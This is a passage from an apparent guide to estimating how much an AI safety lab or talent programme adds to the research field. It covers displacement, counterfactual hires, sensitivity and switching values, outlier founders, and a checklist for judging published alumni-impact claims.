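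The guide also subtracts "leakage", the benefits that go to people outside the target group. A funder with narrow aims may need to make a similar adjustment. If it cares only about technical research and a quarter of the lab's contribution is in policy, it should count about 19 to 34 researcher-years instead of 25 to 45.

### Where the inputs come from

The Homes and Communities Agency ranked the evidence for such inputs. The best is an investigation of the project itself, followed by results from earlier evaluations, adjusted for differences in place and policy. A default value from a guide is adequate only if someone has thought about the choice and explained it. The government has since withdrawn the agency's guide as no longer current, but the ranking is still sensible.

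By this standard, a lab that assumed 50 per cent displacement without asking any hiring managers would have adequate evidence at best. Fifty per cent is the guide's default for "medium" displacement, but the guide's evidence shows that actual displacement can be very different. An evaluation of City Challenge, a British programme for run-down urban areas, estimated displacement of jobs created through training at 8 per cent within the target areas but 80 per cent across the country, so most of the new jobs came at the expense of people elsewhere. Similarly, an alumnus's new employer may gain a great deal from a hire that adds little to the field. However, City Challenge mainly redistributed work, so 80 per cent may be too high for jobs that need scarce skills.

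Half a year is the low end of the range that 80,000 Hours usually assumed for career changes, but it is high compared with what fellows have reported. In a 2024 survey, some MATS alumni said the programme had sped up their publications. If we count a full year for every speed-up of more than six months, and six months for every shorter one, the average over all respondents is still about two months. A lab that employs someone for two years might have a larger effect than a short fellowship.

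The 10 per cent gain in quality is at the top of the starting range from studies of other occupations. In the MATS survey, 8 per cent of alumni said the programme had made their publication "much higher" in quality, but nobody can convert that phrase into a percentage gain. A cautious funder would use the middle figure of 5 per cent, which lowers the marginal contribution to between 20 and 40 researcher-years.

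### Which input matters most?

The range of 25 to 45 reflects only the eight missing people. To test the other inputs, we can start from the midpoint, with 28 people in the field and a contribution of 35, and change one input at a time:

M = (1 − d) × [5(F − B) + sB] + 5qB,

where F is the number of leavers in the field, B the number who would have been there anyway, d the rate of displacement, s the speed-up in years and q the gain in quality.

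| Input | Values tried | Contribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 75% to 25% | 22.5 to 47.5 | 25 |
| People in the field anyway | 26 to 14 | 24.5 to 45.5 | 21 |
| People in the field now | 24 to 32 | 25 to 45 | 20 |
| Speed-up | None to one year | 30 to 40 | 10 |
| Gain in quality | None to 10% | 25 to 35 | 10 |

Displacement matters most to the estimate, and its range comes from the guide's "low" and "high" defaults. The range for the share of people who would have been in the field anyway is the 95 per cent confidence interval from a comparison group of 40. A larger group would narrow this interval.

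The ranking depends on the values we try. A four-year speed-up, the top of 80,000 Hours's usual range, would alone raise the lab's contribution to 70. An evaluator can check whether that is realistic by looking up when the near-misses started work in the field. Laura Thomas-Walters's 2026 audit of 17 talent programmes, *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, suggested a similar check to MATS, since the date of someone's first job is public, even for applicants MATS rejected. If most of the near-misses found a safety job within months, a four-year speed-up is not credible.

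Analysts often show results like these in a tornado diagram, a bar chart with the longest bar at the top. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) points out that such a diagram can't reveal nonlinear relationships. Each input in our formula has a linear effect when the others stay fixed, so the bigger danger is that several inputs are wrong together.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) uses a cube, whose three dimensions are three uncertain inputs, to explain the danger of changing only one input at a time. Someone who does this from the centre can reach the cube's faces but never its corners. All the points they test lie within a sphere that just touches the faces. With five inputs, the equivalent sphere fills about 16 per cent of the space, and with ten, about a quarter of 1 per cent.

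Our lab's contribution is −2.5 researcher-years if all five inputs take their least favourable values, and 85 if they all take their most favourable. The negative figure means that slightly fewer leavers are in the field than would have been there without the lab. Both extremes are unlikely. If every value in each range is equally probable and the inputs are independent, the average contribution is 30, and about nine in ten results fall between roughly 12 and 53, which reflects the uncertainty better than a range of 25 to 45.

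### What would change the decision?

A funder may not need a precise answer. *The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury's rules for assessing public spending, requires at least a sensitivity analysis and switching values for the preferred option. A switching value is how much an input has to change before the option stops being worth the money.

Suppose the money the lab spent on training these 40 people, beyond what it spent on research, would have added 20 researcher-years elsewhere. If we start again from a contribution of 35 researcher-years, the training stops being worthwhile if displacement reaches 80 per cent, or if about 29 of the 40 leavers would have been in the field anyway. Changing only the speed-up or only the gain in quality could not reverse the decision.

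Finding the missing people would not change what the funder should do either. The contribution would fall to 20 only if just 22 leavers were in the field, and the lab already knows of 24. Finding five of the missing eight might make the report look more precise. If one of the five were in the field and four were not, for example, the main range would narrow to between 27.5 and 35. But the funder would learn more by spending the same hours calling hiring managers, especially as the national displacement rate for City Challenge's training is exactly 80 per cent, the rate at which the answer changes.

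Measuring whether a programme works can take as little as a few phone calls, and the effort should depend on the size of the grant. Thomas-Walters notes that Kairos raised $50 million on what it called a "shallow retrospective" of about 80 people. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit thought that organisations at this stage should concentrate on improving their programmes and not measure them at all, which would be reasonable if measurement always meant a large study.

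A funder deciding about the lab's next 40 hires also has to allow for optimism in the lab's forecasts. HM Treasury tells officials to reduce expected benefits at the outset, by an amount based on how wrong similar forecasts have been. If the lab once predicted that 30 of its 40 leavers would stay in the field and only 25 did, the funder should cut the lab's next prediction by a sixth.

### A result near zero

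Suppose a second lab has an equally impressive record. It has found all 40 of its leavers, and 25 are in the field, so it can truthfully claim 125 researcher-years of later work. But it hires people who have already completed well-known fellowships. Most had offers from other labs that would have trained them just as well and as quickly, so there is no speed-up or gain in quality. Judging by the near-misses, 24 would have been in the field anyway.

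The lab therefore added one person, who took a junior job at an organisation with a fixed number of posts. If displacement is 90 per cent, the lab contributed

(1 − 0.9) × 5 × (25 − 24) = 0.5 researcher-years.

There is some evidence that junior jobs are this easy to fill. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), citing her then-unpublished research, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. But it also reports that many fellowships don't fill all their places, so organisers may think most of the applicants they reject are unsuitable. In that case, displacement would be lower than the number of applicants implies.

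Even if the result is near zero, the lab's own research may justify its budget. But its director shouldn't use the alumni record to ask for more money.

### One founder

The first lab's result would change far more if one of its leavers had founded an important organisation. Suppose an evaluator values the organisation's first five years of work at 150 researcher-years. Without the organisation, its staff would have done half of that work in other jobs, and the founder would have done five years of ordinary research. If the organisation would never have existed without the lab, the lab added 150 − 75 − 5 = 70 researcher-years. The other 39 leavers together account for about 34 researcher-years.

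| What the lab did for the founder | From the founder | Lab's total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 34 |
| Brought the organisation forward by a year | 14 | 48 |
| Made the difference with a probability of 50% | 35 | 69 |
| Certainly made the difference | 70 | 104 |

A guess about one conversation or friendship at the lab now affects the estimate more than all the evidence about the other 39 people. The evaluator should interview the founder, the co-founders and the first donors before spending more time on anyone else. The Apollo Research founder's answer about MATS belongs in the bottom row of the table, while the Timaeus founder's answer is closer to the second.

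If the organisation is harmful, the same reasoning can make the lab's total negative. Suppose it does 150 researcher-years' worth of damage, half of which its staff would have done elsewhere. The remaining 75, plus the founder's five lost years of safety research, give a net harm of 80. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the organisation would not have existed without the lab, the lab's share of that harm is 40 and its total is 34 − 40 = −6. HM Treasury warns that a confidence interval often fails to capture rare but extreme costs, so the lab should report a case like this separately instead of just widening the range.

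### When to subtract the lab's own losses

Suppose each departure leaves a post empty for three months, and colleagues spend a combined three months finding and training a replacement. The organisation then loses 20 researcher-years to forty departures, nearly as much as the bottom of the main range.

If a funder is relying on a plan that promises 100 researcher-years with every post full, it should subtract the 20 lost and add the alumni's 25 to 45, for a total of 105 to 125. If the funder has instead measured the lab's work, its figure of 80 researcher-years already includes the losses, so it only needs to add the alumni's years to reach the same total.

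### How to report the result

The gross record, the marginal contribution and any share of the credit should be on separate lines so that readers don't confuse them. The first lab might report its result this way if none of its former staff is a founder.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gross record | 40 leavers. After five years, 24 in the field, 8 outside it, 8 not found. 120 to 160 researcher-years |
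| Marginal contribution | 25 to 45 researcher-years, allowing only for the missing people. About 12 to 53 if all five inputs vary |
| Shared credit | 28 of the 70 researcher-years that all the claimants added together, by Shapley value |
| Main assumptions | 20 people in the field anyway, 50% displacement, half-year speed-up, 10% better work |
| Evidence | 40 near-misses. Replies from 26 of 40 leavers (65%) and 7 of 10 hiring managers |
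| Other claimants | Two fellowships, three universities and the alumni's later employers, all by name |
| Exceptional or disputed cases | No one accounts for more than a tenth of the total. Two leavers build AI products |

The shared-credit line starts from the 70 researcher-years that all the claimants jointly added. The lab's 40 per cent share applies to that total, not to its own marginal contribution of 35. A lab without enough evidence to estimate the joint total should leave this line blank.

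The lab should also say whether each weakness probably makes the result too high or too low. MATS does this in an analysis of its 2025 alumni survey. It describes the survey as evidence about the upper limit of its impact because successful people were more likely to reply. The same analysis treats a blank answer about funding as no funding, which would make the funding figure too low. Both choices are acceptable because readers can see them.

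Everything should be on one dated page, and fundraising appeals and job advertisements should quote from it. Thomas-Walters found that several programmes gave different figures in different places. She didn't suspect malice, because an organisation can easily leave old numbers online after updating its evidence.

### A checklist for someone else's estimate

| Question | Sign of an error |
|---|---|
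| How many people does the percentage cover? | There is no count, or the count changes between pages |
| What happened to the people nobody could find? | The percentage covers only those who replied |
| When did the work happen? | The total includes work "during or since" the job |
| What would the same people have done anyway? | The estimate counts whole careers, or everyone who got a job |
| Who is in the comparison group? | It includes every rejected applicant, even those with no chance of a place |
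| Who else would have done the job? | The estimate treats each placement as a new person in the field |
| Does one person dominate? | The average is far above the median, or there is no median |
| Could some of the work be harmful? | There is only a net figure, or no mention of AI products |
| Who else claims the same work? | The claims add up to more than the joint total, or the lab has multiplied its marginal contribution by a share of the credit |
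| How uncertain is the result? | There is one exact figure, or a range that reflects only one input |

Estimates rarely account for displacement. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that had come close to addressing it, 80,000 Hours, which said that in 15 of its headhunting placements the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired. We still can't tell from this whom the employers would have hired instead.

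The checklist can be applied quickly to two claims from the audit. LASR Labs, a research programme, told potential applicants that 90 per cent of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but gave no count. The Talos Fellowship told donors that 70 per cent of its alumni, or 58 out of 83, had done so. Talos's claim is more useful, despite the lower percentage, because a reader can test it. If half of the 83 would have found such work anyway, Talos added about 16 people to the field. If displacement was also 50 per cent, it added about 8. Both 50 per cent figures come from our invented lab. Talos may have good reasons to reject them, but it would have to publish its own.
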